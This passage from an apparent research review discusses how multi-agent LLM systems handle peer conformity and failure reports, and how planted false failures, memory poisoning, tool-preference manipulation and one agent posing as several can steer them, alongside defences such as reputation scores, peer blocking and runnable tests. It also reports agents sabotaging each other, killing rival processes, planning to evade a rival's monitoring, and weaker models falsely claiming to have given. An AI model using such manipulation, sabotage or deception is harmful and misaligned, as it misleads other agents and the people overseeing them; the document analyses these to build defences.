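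Always siding with the minority would lower accuracy by 19 points, so the researchers trained a small statistical classifier to estimate from the debate log whether the minority was right. Its 22 features include how many endorsements each side received, whether the lone agent kept its position and added new arguments, and how many agents switched sides without a substantive reason. The idea is that a majority deserves less trust if its members joined without arguments of their own, or if the minority's reasoning drew almost as much support. The classifier overturns the vote only if its estimate exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across the six tests.

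It overturned 48 votes, correcting 39 and spoiling 9. The net gain of 30 answers raised accuracy by 1.71 points out of a possible 10. When GPT-4o judged the same logs, it corrected 70 votes but spoiled 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. He and colleagues suggest that the judge shared the debaters' blind spots. It also intervened far more often, and a more cautious judge might have done less damage.

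The classifier worked best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were correct, probably because an arithmetic slip leaves clear traces in a discussion. On common-sense questions, it corrected three votes and made two correct ones wrong. The gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold using the same questions they used to measure it. With one threshold for all the tests, the gain was at most 1.08 points. The method also needs training questions with known answers, which a team of agents working on a new problem won't have.

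### When one agent holds the decisive fact

In all these experiments, agents receive the same question and no private evidence. But an agent whose approach has failed has seen something its peers haven't. Psychologists study this situation with a task called a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favour the worse option, and the group can find the better one only if members share what they alone know. *Consilience* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis which found that human groups spend far more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only some members know, and choose correctly less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts.

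A team of four coding agents might have to choose between two libraries. All four know that one library is faster and better documented, but only one has seen it corrupt data under the load the project expects. If that agent doesn't mention the failure, or the others count its report as one vote against three, the team will choose the wrong library.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, such as hiring someone or buying a property, with two options each and 400 runs per model. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option by majority in about 85% of runs, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time, so most groups gained little or nothing from their discussion. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing or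 trusting information rather than at weighing it.

Mythos 5 was also among the best models in a separate test of how well agents learn to discount a source that lies, so it didn't succeed on hidden profiles just by believing everything it was told. This is the most encouraging result on whether agents can use a peer's information selectively, and it comes from a much stronger model than any in the debate experiments above. The conformity rates of older and smaller models may therefore be a poor guide to how the strongest current ones behave. But the result covers one model in one type of task, and Anthropic does not report how often its groups failed because the agent with the decisive fact didn't share it and how often because the others dismissed it.

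### Choosing a remedy

Telling agents to stand firm is the simplest remedy, but it mostly doesn't work. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such prompts, including one of their own that asked agents to judge each answer on its merits. Every prompt that clearly helped models keep right answers against wrong peers also made them reject more corrections from right peers. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, reduced switches from right to wrong answers on MMLU by 7.9 points but reduced corrections by 15.3 points. By the accounting identity, a prompt with these effects raises accuracy only if right agents face wrong groups about twice as often as wrong agents face right groups. Similarly, when Hao and colleagues urged the agents most likely to switch to think independently, harmful and helpful changes both fell, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

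Asking the model to reason through the problem before answering helped more, but only where reasoning could produce the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences on MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found that models then kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Neither rate changed much on questions of recall. On the harder GPQA questions, which these models usually got wrong, reasoning made them more likely to stick to their answers and less likely to accept corrections, as the prompts had. An agent seems to need a way to check answers without relying on its peers. Running code or looking up a source should be more reliable than reasoning alone, though the researchers haven't tested this yet.

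Having agents answer in private first takes little extra compute and preserves votes that discussion hasn't influenced. Developers should probably also let each agent see its own first answer during the debate. Three of the four models that Ni and Zou tested gave in less often when they could see it, and the difference was very large for Qwen3.5-4B. But Llama gave in more often, so this is worth testing on the model in use.

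Hiding identities removes a cue that agents use badly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models conform more to wrong answers from peers they regard as part of their own group, and less to those from outsiders. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives examples in which an agent reached the right conclusion but still deferred to a peer whose identity it could see, whereas agents in anonymous debates paid more attention to the arguments. But identity can also be useful, for example in showing whether five reports come from five copies of one model. A designer could remove the names and still tell agents how many independent sources there are.

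There is less reason to hide how confident peers say they are. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, wrong peers were less persuasive to at least 21 of the 23 models when they claimed certainty than when they gave the same answer plainly. The confidence effect that Cho and colleagues measured depends instead on how likely the peer's answer already seems to the agent, which no display setting can hide.

Voting without discussion is a good default when all the agents have the same information. In Choi and colleagues' tests, it generally did as well as debate and used far fewer tokens. It is the wrong choice for hidden profiles, because most members would vote on incomplete facts. Reports of failure often involve hidden profiles, since only the agent that made the attempt knows what happened. In these cases, it might make sense for agents to record a private judgement, then share what they observed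 without saying which option they favour, and only then vote. Agents would hear the decisive observation without having a majority to follow, but developers would need to test whether this works better than an ordinary debate.

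## How planted failures can steer agents

An agent can check a peer's report of a failure only by repeating the attempt, which is the work the report is meant to save. An adversary can exploit this by planting a failure, because agents that believe it will avoid an approach that works.

### Why a false failure may outlast a false success

If an adversary reports that a bad approach works, agents try it, most of them fail, and their results contradict the report. But if the adversary reports that a good approach fails, agents that believe the report never try the approach, so they don't discover that the report is false. This is reasoning, not an experimental finding. The mechanism is the same as in learning failures, except that the misleading result comes from an adversary rather than from bad luck.

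The difference depends on how many agents test a report for themselves:

average number of agents until one contradicts the report = 1 ÷ (share that try the approach × chance that a trial contradicts the report)

In the earlier worked example, a competent agent succeeds 70% of the time with a working approach and fails 95% of the time with a bad one. Suppose that 90% of agents try an approach after reading that it works, and 5% try one after reading that it fails. On average, it then takes 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95), or about 1.2, readers to produce the first result that contradicts a false report of success, compared with 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7), or about 29, for a false report of failure.

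One contradicting result may not be enough to correct a planted one, but a false failure is easier to correct than a false success. A success is 14 times as likely with a working approach as with a bad one (0.70 ÷ 0.05), so after a false failure, a single real success lifts an agent's belief that the approach works from 0.42 to 0.91. A false success raises that belief from 0.70 to 0.97, and it then takes four real failures, or about five agents, to bring it below one half. False failures last because so few agents test the approach after seeing one.

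The argument has exceptions. A false report of success can do all its damage in one trial if the recommended tool steals data, and it can go undetected through many trials if the approach is mediocre instead of useless. A false report of failure won't last long where testing is easy, as with the payments service's error codes.

### Attacks on bandit algorithms

The best formal support comes from research on multi-armed bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who wants a learner to keep choosing an inferior arm, the target. The attacker sees each choice and can alter the reward before the learner sees it, but doesn't know the arms' true average rewards. Whenever the learner pulls a different arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The attacker leaves the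 target's rewards unchanged.

The attack works against two standard algorithms, UCB and ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally picks at random. If ε-greedy explores less and less over time, as its designers recommend, the total change the attacker has to make to the payoffs over T rounds is at most on the order of

(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ) × log T + σK√(log T)

where each Δ is the amount by which an arm beats the target, K is the number of arms and σ measures the noise in payoffs. The formula leaves out factors that grow even more slowly. Going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles the first term, while the number of choices under the attacker's control grows a thousandfold. In a simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse arm 156 times without the attack and all but two times with it.

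Jun and colleagues also explain why the attacker lowers the good arms' payoffs instead of raising the target's. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly every round, so an attacker who inflated the target's payoffs would have to falsify nearly every result, and the total falsification would grow in proportion to T. Lowering the good arms' payoffs requires falsifying few results, because the learner soon stops pulling those arms.

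An attacker who can rewrite every result is unusually powerful. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who can only add false records with plausible values, which is closer to the situation in a store where anyone can post. The number of false records needed depends on how good the targeted approach looks. If an approach has succeeded in 60% of its recorded trials and the attacker wants the record to show 30%, they need to add one false failure for each genuine record.

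Once an arm's average is far enough below the target's, Zeng and colleagues prove that UCB will, with high probability, leave that arm alone until at least round

e^(N × δ²)

where N is the number of records for the arm, true and false together, and δ is a margin that the attacker chooses. Doubling N squares the number of that round. They call this the suppression principle, because the learner's own exploration rule keeps it away from the arm without further effort from the attacker. They extend the idea to ε-greedy and to Thompson sampling, another common algorithm, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best.

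Planted failures weaken the earlier remedy of having a few optimists in the group, because they shrink an optimist's bonus for a rarely tried option just as real failures do. In the earlier example, adding six planted failures to the one real failure would cut the better option's score to √(1/7), or about 0.38. That is below the other option's true success rate of 40%, so optimists of that kind would probably never return to the better option.

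Sharing results can also spread the damage. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, show that when all agents have the same arms, an attacker can make them all choose the target almost always by manipulating what a single agent observes. The total manipulation needed again grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When agents have different arms, steering them to a target requires manipulation proportional to the number of rounds, but the attacker can still cause lasting losses for many of them with much less.

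These theorems apply to algorithms that average numbers and can't examine why an attempt failed. A language model can read the trace and look for inconsistencies, but it might also abandon an option after one persuasive post, whereas UCB would need many records. The results show that planted failures can work with little effort from the attacker, but not how often they would work on language models.

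### How far to discount a failure report

An agent that knows some reports are false should still learn from them, only less. Suppose that 30% of reports come from adversaries who report a failure whatever the truth, and the rest come from honest, competent peers. The chance of reading a failure report is then

- if the approach works: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.51
- if it does not: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965

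The multiplier is 0.51 ÷ 0.965, or about 0.53, instead of 0.32. An agent that started at 0.70 should therefore lower its belief to about 0.55, not 0.42. If it is 50% confident in some alternative, it will switch if it takes the report at face value, but stay with the original approach if it discounts the report correctly.

Adversaries send only 30% of all reports in this example but 46% of the failure reports, because honest peers often have successes to report. Reports of success keep their full weight, since these adversaries never send any, but honest warnings lose some of theirs. Belief also stops at 0.55 after a real failure of a bad approach, so even when adversaries fool nobody, agents will try more bad approaches than they would if they could trust every report.

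Discounting failure reports correctly matters more when they are repeated. Three reports from honest, independent peers would lower an agent's belief from 0.70 to 0.07. If each reporter has a separate 30% chance of being an adversary, belief should fall to 0.26. If all three reports come from one such source describing one attempt, it should fall only to 0.55. An adversary with three accounts can therefore push a trusting agent to 0.07 when the evidence supports 0.55.

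### Motives and points of entry

The most obvious motive for planting a failure is commercial. A vendor could falsely report that a rival's library fails under load, and agents that choose their own tools would move to the vendor's product. Companies already try to influence AI systems with false praise. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 investigation in which paid services posted many articles online about a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

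Someone who knows of a security flaw might want to hide it. If agents share a search for flaws, as Anthropic's 45 agents did, that person could steer them away from the flawed module by posting that it has already been searched without result. The agent that judged findings in that experiment would not catch this lie, because a report of an empty search contains no finding to judge. An adversary might also want to waste a competitor's computing budget by making the competitor's agents rebuild something that already works.

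The adversary can be another copy of the same model. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to one server program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. In every model tested, the agents soon assumed that their peers were obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work, for example with scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. One agent planned to make its program identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone. In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

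Sabotage of this kind can produce a staged failure. If sabotage keeps crashing an agent's process, the agent's log of the crashes would be accurate, but the crashes wouldn't show whether its approach works. Checking that the log is genuine would not help a later reader, who would need to know why the process stopped.

An adversary can also post a false report on a public board, argue for it in a debate, or get it into an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways outside content reaches long-term memory. An agent may save it when following an instruction in the content, when following a standing instruction to keep useful information, when condensing a long history, or when turning a finished task into a reusable procedure. The attacker only needs access to a web page, document or message that the agent will read, not to the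 memory itself.

A planted failure suits the second route particularly well. "This library corrupts large files" looks like useful information and contains no command that a filter might recognise. Agents also tend to treat repeated claims as important when they condense their history, which helps an adversary who posts the same warning in several places. Dash and colleagues' attacks on two agent systems succeeded 50.46% of the time on average, and more often against the system that read and wrote memory more readily. Their six classes of attack include invented facts and invented records of past successes, but no class is specifically for invented failures.

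### How well agents resist a lying source

Anthropic tested whether models notice that one of their sources is lying. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted scouts, each of which reported part of the truth, for example the speed of one route. One scout also lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could work this out because the scouts' reports overlapped and a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

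Anthropic compared the listeners with a simple policy that averaged all the reports and another that dropped the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models also did better across the other scenarios. The strongest model could evidently discount an unreliable source without a warning, at least when it heard from that source repeatedly.

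The experiment tested false reports in general, and Anthropic does not separate lies that made a good route look bad from lies that made a bad one look good. The scouts also kept reporting no matter what the listener chose, so a listener who believed a lie could still receive evidence against it. Believing a planted failure would cut off that evidence. A reader of a public store may see each author only once and so have no track record to judge them by.

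A single compromised agent can mislead a debate by posing as several agents. In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) compromised one of four debating agents and had it write messages that looked like answers from additional agents, all supporting the same wrong result. Accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a set of questions about logical fallacies. The honest agents also kept rechecking their work, so the debates used more than three times as many tokens on average. The attack remained effective when one of six agents was compromised.

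Cui and Du planted false answers rather than false failure reports. Their percentages suggest that each set had as few as 15 questions, and the models are old. They observed that reasoning models trusted their own first answers more and resisted the planted ones better. Still, the trick carries over easily to failure reports, because an agent that can pass for three can give one report the effect of the three posts in the Bayes example.

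### How well agents resist false memories

Several benchmarks test how misleading content in an agent's memory affects it. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short history of past experiences, let them form a memory from it, and then asked them to make a related decision. They counted only decisions that a model got right both without a memory and with an accurate one. The table shows how often a manipulated history changed the model's answer on multiple-choice tests to the one the attacker wanted.

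| Model | Three of four records forged | Genuine records, selectively kept | Genuine records, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.1% | 52.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.1% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48.7% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2% | 68.9% | 56.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.8% | 71.3% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.5% | 84.3% | 95.1% |

The models can be compared only roughly, because each qualified for a different set of decisions. A biased selection of genuine records misled five of the six models more effectively than forged records did. An adversary who can delete or bury reports of success might therefore make a good approach look like a failure without writing anything false. Claude Sonnet 5 made the right decision 47.6% of the time when Pan and colleagues showed it only the four selected records, and 93.7% of the time when they showed it all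 nine.

MemForm did not specifically test false failures. The researchers' example of a forged record is a false success, in which an agent merges two unrelated customer support tickets and the merger supposedly goes well. The models also had no way to verify a record, so the experiment shows how they learn from a bad history but not whether they would have checked it. The best of five existing defences reduced the forgeries' success rate against DeepSeek-V4-Flash only from 66.2% to 60.7%, and a keyword filter had no effect.

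*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted content over a longer period, putting one malicious instruction into a tool's output and then letting agents carry on with ordinary tasks across five memory systems. GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the instruction's wording, the range was 9% to 46%. Memory systems often stored the instruction but failed to retrieve it, and agents that retrieved the unrefined version acted on it at most a quarter of the time.

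A fuller memory weakened the attack. With mixed tasks and about 50 ordinary conversations already stored, agents carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With one memory system, though, they still did so at least once in 45% of runs. Yang and colleagues also found that agents made new copies of the instruction when they recorded tasks in which they had followed it. A planted failure might spread in a similar way if an agent that heeds it records that it avoided the approach, and later agents read that record as a second warning.

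This study tested planted instructions, whose effects are easier to detect than those of false failures. A monitor can notice when an agent follows a malicious instruction, for example by sending an invoice to a stranger. If an agent believes a false failure, it just avoids that tool and chooses another, which looks normal.

The closest existing test to a planted failure measured how posts influence an agent's choice of tools. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had agents read posts on a simulated social platform and then handle 500 requests for which several tools were available. In the attack they designed, the attacker's post quoted a conversation with its user, and the agent reading it often wrongly stored that user's favourite tool in memory as its own user's preference. Agents then chose the attacker's tool 92.37% of the time on average, across six models and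 five memory systems.

That attack involved no failure, but Bu and colleagues compared it with an older method that exaggerates the merits of the attacker's tool and discredits its rivals. The older method succeeded 74.04% of the time on average, though results varied widely. GPT-5.6-Terra chose the promoted tool in at least 99% of requests with every memory system, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it in only about 10% with one of them. Another method, which relied on attractive names and descriptions, averaged 59.48%. Discrediting rivals may explain part of the difference, but the two methods differ in other ways, and no condition used criticism alone.

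More encouragingly, agents in the study chose the attacker's tool only about 9% of the time when memory correctly recorded that a preference belonged to the attacker or its user, though the researchers could measure this in only two memory systems. Agents did consider the source of a claim when they knew it, but they had usually lost track of it.

Agents can also keep accepting false claims after the agent that spread them is gone. Yu and colleagues placed one fabricator among five honest agents, who exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared collection of web pages. The fabricator promoted invented claims that a named thing belonged to a certain category. When asked directly, ten models accepted at most 9.1% of such claims. After ten rounds of interaction, they accepted between 33.7% and 96.0%, depending on the model and on which agents could communicate. The researchers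 also tested removing the fabricator partway through with two of the models, and acceptance changed by less than one percentage point over the remaining rounds.

These were false facts about invented things, not false reports of failure. The shared pages initially contained nothing that contradicted them, so accepting them was sometimes reasonable. The agents also had no way to test a claim, which makes the experiment a fair analogy for a planted failure that every agent heeds. In both cases no new evidence arrives, and the claim can persist through old posts and memories alone.

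### The missing experiment

None of these studies planted a false failure on its own, and possibly no published experiment has, so the evidence that planted failures would steer language model agents is indirect. A direct test would need a task with an automatic score and two approaches, A and B, where A works much better and agents usually choose it when they work alone. Agents would arrive one at a time, read a shared store, pick an approach and add their real result.

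Each group's store would start with one of four notes of equal length and detail:

- a false report that A fails
- a false report that B works
- a true report that B fails
- a note about something unrelated

The unrelated note gives the normal rate at which agents choose A. The drop below that rate after the false failure measures how far the lie steers them. The true failure helps identify agents that ignore every warning, which would otherwise look resistant without having any judgement. This comparison would be informative only if some agents would try B without a warning.

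Researchers could test the asymmetry by counting how many agents act before a real result contradicts each false report, and how many more act before choices return to normal. If the argument is right, the false failure should usually last longer, and some groups should never produce a result that contradicts it. The difference should widen as trials become more expensive. If both false reports last equally long, agents are probably testing warnings more often than expected.

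A second version could tell agents that 30% of reporters always claim failure, and ask for their confidence in A before and after they read the report. If the task matched the earlier figures, a second answer near 0.42 would mean they ignored the warning about liars, and one near 0.55 would mean they discounted the report correctly. Posting the same failure under three names would show whether they mistake one source for several. The experiment would need many groups because agents that share a store influence each other, so each group counts as only one observation of how long a lie lasts.

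## Checks on failure reports, and their limits

Before an agent acts on a reported failure, the agent or the system storing the report can check the reporter's record, screen the report, require evidence or repeat the attempt. Checks that only compare reports with one another stop working when enough of the reports are false. Checks that repeat the attempt are more robust but use more tokens.

### Scoring reputations

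A reputation system collects ratings of agents and tools so that strangers can decide how far to rely on them. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present one called Cairn. After an agent uses a tool, a data source or another agent, it submits a rating s from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), with a weight w for the strength of its evidence. Cairn keeps a favourable tally α and an unfavourable tally β, which both start at 1. Each rating adds w × s to α and w × (1 − s) to β. The score is

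score = c × α ÷ (α + β) + (1 − c) × ½, with c = n ÷ (n + 3)

where n is the total that ratings have added to the two tallies. With few ratings, c is small and the score stays near ½.

A single false report therefore does little damage. One full-weight zero lowers a new tool's score from 0.50 to 0.46, three lower it to 0.35, and ten to 0.18. Ratings lose half their weight every three days, so if nobody adds another, the tool with ten zeros recovers to 0.44 after nine days. This decay helps keep planted failures from lowering a score indefinitely, but true warnings fade just as fast, and an adversary can post more false reports.

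Chard and colleagues tested a slightly more cautious version of this formula in simulations where agents picked a peer, gave it a task and rated the result. Some agents were "slanderers", which always answered wrongly and gave every peer a zero. The system almost never condemned an honest agent while slanderers were in the minority, but it condemned nearly all honest agents as slanderers approached half the population.

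Arithmetic explains why the breakdown is so sudden. An honest agent that always answers correctly gets 1 from honest raters and 0 from slanderers, so its average rating is roughly the share of raters that are honest. That average is 0.55 with 45% slanderers and 0.45 with 55%. Pulling a score towards ½ never moves it across ½, so a system that uses ½ as its cutoff goes from right to wrong about every honest agent at nearly the same share of slanderers.

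The way agents use the scores also affects how well the system identifies bad agents. Chard and colleagues measured this for agents that always gave wrong answers, using the F1 score, which is 1 if the system identifies all of them and flags nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked peers at random and 0.94 when they favoured peers with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to use any peer with a low score or too few ratings. The rejected peers got no work, so nobody could rate them, just as agents in a learning failure get no new information about an option they have stopped choosing.

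Cairn's formula also doesn't account for whether a rater's earlier ratings were accurate. The simulated slanderers did bad work, which exposed them, but an adversary that works well and lies only about its rivals would keep a good score. Agents also don't always find the warnings that exist, so an agent shouldn't conclude that a tool is safe because it found none. In Cairn's live collection of 933 ratings, a search by task description returned the right tool or data source among the top five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time when most of that tool or source's ratings were negative.

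An adversary can also earn a good reputation honestly, then use it to pass off one important lie. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents debating where the centre of a circle lies. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records all answer (3, 1). If votes are weighted by past performance, the three can win. The paper's system therefore also judges each current answer, and caps the combined influence of agents built on the same model. On a mathematics test, it averaged 61.95% accuracy under attack, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. The cap works only if the system knows which agents share a model. The judgement of each answer also depends partly on how many other agents agree with it, which counts against a lone agent that is right.

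Agents can also spread reputations without a central score. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents played a game in which a donor could give up a little to provide a larger benefit to a recipient. No pair met twice, so a donor gained from generosity only if other agents heard about it. After each round, the recipient posted a public message about the donor. The researchers then added two colluding agents that never gave anything, praised each other and invented criticism of the rest. With most of the eight models tested, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. Capable agents compared the messages with their own experience and discounted the false criticism.

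These agents could meet the colluders and see them refuse to give, an advantage that readers of failure reports often lack. The study still supports writing reports that say more than "failed". When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had a convention for what the digits meant, and several models did worse even with one.

### Blocking peers whose advice proves bad

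Research on multi-armed bandits offers a check with a mathematical guarantee. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) considers n honest and m malicious agents choosing among K options. Each honest agent permanently tests a small share of the options, about K ÷ n of them. It occasionally asks a random peer which option is best and adds that option to its tests. If every agent is honest, knowledge of the best option spreads and no agent has to test all K. But a single malicious agent that suggests options at random eventually makes every honest agent try all the bad ones, which cancels the long-run benefit of cooperating.

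The remedy is to block peers whose suggestions do badly. If a suggested option doesn't become the one an agent uses most in the next phase, the agent ignores the peer that suggested it. In the simplest version, the block lasts until the square of the current round, so a bad suggestion in round 10 leads to a block until round 100, and one in round 1,000 to a block until round 1,000,000. Early blocks are short because honest agents also give bad advice before they have enough data. Persistent liars soon face blocks so long that they can do little more harm. Whatever the malicious agents do, an honest agent's regret over T rounds is at most on the order of

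(m + K ÷ n) × log T ÷ Δ

where Δ is the gap between the best option and each of the others. An agent working alone has K in place of the bracket. With 100 options, 25 honest agents and 10 malicious ones, the bracket is 14 instead of 100, although the formula leaves out constants that reduce the advantage. In simulations with these numbers, blocking cut regret by more than half compared with the same algorithm without it.

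This guarantee holds even if malicious agents greatly outnumber honest ones, provided they are few compared with the number of options, because each honest agent tests every suggestion for itself. Methods that filter messages by comparing them tend to need an honest majority, as Cairn does. For example, *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) proves its guarantee for networks in which fewer than half of each agent's neighbours are malicious.

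However, the agents in the blocking model share suggestions for what to test, not warnings that prevent tests. The model also assumes that at least one honest agent has the best option in its permanent share of options and keeps testing it regardless of what others say. Developers could copy this by assigning each abandoned approach to an agent that occasionally retries it.

Blocking can also cut honest agents off from each other. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) studies networks where agents can talk only to their neighbours. In one example, n honest agents stand in a line and share one malicious neighbour, which tricks them into blocking each other repeatedly. News of the best option may then take on the order of e^(e^(n/3)) rounds to reach the end of the line, which for 12 agents is more than 10²³. The paper proposes that an agent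 block a peer only after its own view of the best option has stopped changing. With this rule, the best option spreads much sooner, and in the long run only malicious agents directly connected to an agent hurt its performance.

### False names, weak agents and hidden failures

Reputation and blocking depend on each agent keeping one name. In a Sybil attack, one party opens many accounts and could gain the majority needed to break Cairn. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that this threat remains. Blocking degrades more gradually because each new name adds one to m, but each name also starts with a clean record.

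Wilson proposes tying cq accounts to verified people or organisations. Another option is to require a deposit that contributors lose if their entries prove bad. Wilson is wary of relying on deposits because a rich vendor could treat losing them as the price of promoting its product, and suggests giving more weight to independent confirmation and human review.

Honest reports can also mislead if the agents making them are weak. Suppose a tool works for 95% of strong agents and 20% of weak ones. If half the raters are weak, the average rating is about 58%, which describes neither group's experience. Blocking the weak agents would punish them for telling the truth. A better approach would be to record each reporter's model and its success rate on similar tasks, so that readers can discount failures reported by weak agents, as in the earlier Bayes example.

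Reputation can also discourage agents from admitting failure. In Cairn's simulation, unreliable agents' final scores differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average. Such accurate scores help anyone choosing an agent, but every recorded failure may lose an agent future work, so its operator has a reason to hide failures. When Zhu and colleagues let donors report their own behaviour, strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest, but weaker models sometimes gave nothing and claimed to have given. It's unclear how much of this dishonesty came from concern for reputation.

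One way to reduce the incentive is to score an agent's reports separately from its work, and to give it credit when another agent reproduces a failure it reported. Another is to leave the reporting to someone else, as Wang did with a separate curator. Similarly, Cairn has an optional add-on in which a small model rates each tool call from an excerpt of the result. An adversary might exploit this too, because the add-on gives its lowest rating to content containing instructions aimed at agents. Someone who can comment on a rival's page could plant such instructions there to get the page rated zero.

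### Review before and after storage

A store can screen reports before other agents see them. *First Line of Defense for cq* describes a screening step called VIBE✓, which sorts the cq entries an agent drafts from a finished session into "clean", "soft concern" and "hard finding". A soft concern comes with a one-line reason and a hard finding with a suggested rewrite, and the developer decides what to store. In one example, an entry about a database timeout would have revealed an internal network address.

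Screening of this kind suits problems that are visible in the text. A planted failure such as "this library corrupts large files" could pass because it contains no secret or suspicious command. Wilson says human reviewers can judge whether an entry looks correct and safe, but concedes that this is "not verification of the underlying observation", because they can't reproduce the agent's conditions. *First Line of Defense for cq* warns that people tend to trust automated decisions over their own judgement, and that a developer facing a deadline may approve entries without scrutiny.

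After an entry is stored, cq relies on other agents to confirm it or flag it as wrong. Commonplace, a related project, inspected cq's code and found that each confirmation adds 0.1 to an entry's confidence and each flag subtracts 0.15. Entries start at 0.5, so three confirmations from accomplices would raise a false warning to 0.8, and two flags would bring it back to 0.5. In the version Commonplace inspected, the code for adding and searching entries did not yet use the identity checks and automatic filters in cq's design.

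The launch post, *cq*, sums up the principle as "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." This works better for recommendations than for warnings, because agents may confirm a false warning in good faith. Suppose an entry claims that library A corrupts large files and recommends library B. An agent switches to B, finds that it works, and confirms the entry. The agent has tested only the recommendation, but its confirmation raises confidence in the warning too. Developers could prevent this by having agents confirm the two parts separately.

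### Evidence that a reader can run

Contributors can attach logs to a failure report, but an adversary can invent a log as easily as the claim itself, or stage a failure and attach a genuine log of it. The detail in a log may also make a lie more persuasive, as false explanations did in the debate experiments by Hao and colleagues.

A test that readers can run themselves is better evidence. The contributor could attach a script that writes a large file with a stated version of the library, reads it back and compares the two. Readers could then check whether the corruption happens on their own machines instead of relying on the contributor's account.

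The Bayes example from the last section shows how much this could help. In that example, 30% of reporters were adversaries who always claimed failure, so a failure report should have lowered belief that an approach works only from 0.70 to 0.55. Suppose every report must now include a test that fails when a reader runs it, and that adversaries can easily write one for a bad approach but for only one in ten working approaches. A report with such a test should then lower belief to 0.37, so honest warnings regain most of their effect on belief.

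Readers still need to check what the script does. It could be an attack, so they should run it in isolation. It could also fail for an irrelevant reason, such as an outdated version or a setting that nobody would use, in which case every reader will reproduce a meaningless failure. And a script can't settle some failures, such as a disappointing week-long training run, because they are too expensive to repeat or the results vary too much between runs.

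### When a retest pays

The remaining check is to try the option again. A retest is worth running when

chance that the option works × gain if it does > cost of the retest

assuming that agents would otherwise avoid the option and that one retest settles the question. The gain includes what every later agent saves.

Suppose an agent discounts a failure report and believes the option has a 0.55 chance of working. A working option would save each agent 20,000 tokens compared with the alternative. A retest takes 60,000 tokens. For one agent, the expected gain is only 11,000 tokens, so the retest isn't worthwhile. If 15 agents face the same choice and can all read the result, the expected gain is 165,000 tokens. A retest is worthwhile with as few as six agents.

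A retest may fail even though the option works. If a competent agent succeeds 70% of the time with a working option, the expected gain for 15 agents falls to about 116,000 tokens, still nearly twice what the retest uses. If the retest fails, the estimated probability that the option works drops to 0.28. The expected gain from a second retest would then be about 59,000 tokens, less than it would use, so the group should stop. With 100 agents, up to three retests would be worthwhile. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, so it would be better to use a different model for each one.

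If a store retested every warning, an adversary could also drain its budget by posting false ones, which take very few tokens to write. It makes more sense to retest the warnings that affect many agents, and to require a runnable test from unknown contributors before retesting theirs. Some reported failures, such as a command deleting customer data, are too dangerous to repeat except on a copy of the system.

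### Suspicion and the lone witness

Making agents more suspicious protects them from liars, but it also makes them ignore an honest agent that has seen something nobody else has. Anthropic draws this conclusion from two of its experiments. Agents did badly with the lying scout when they believed too much, and groups in the hidden-profile test could fail by dismissing the one member with the decisive fact. The prompts that Hussain and Nielbo used to make models stand firm had the same trade-off.

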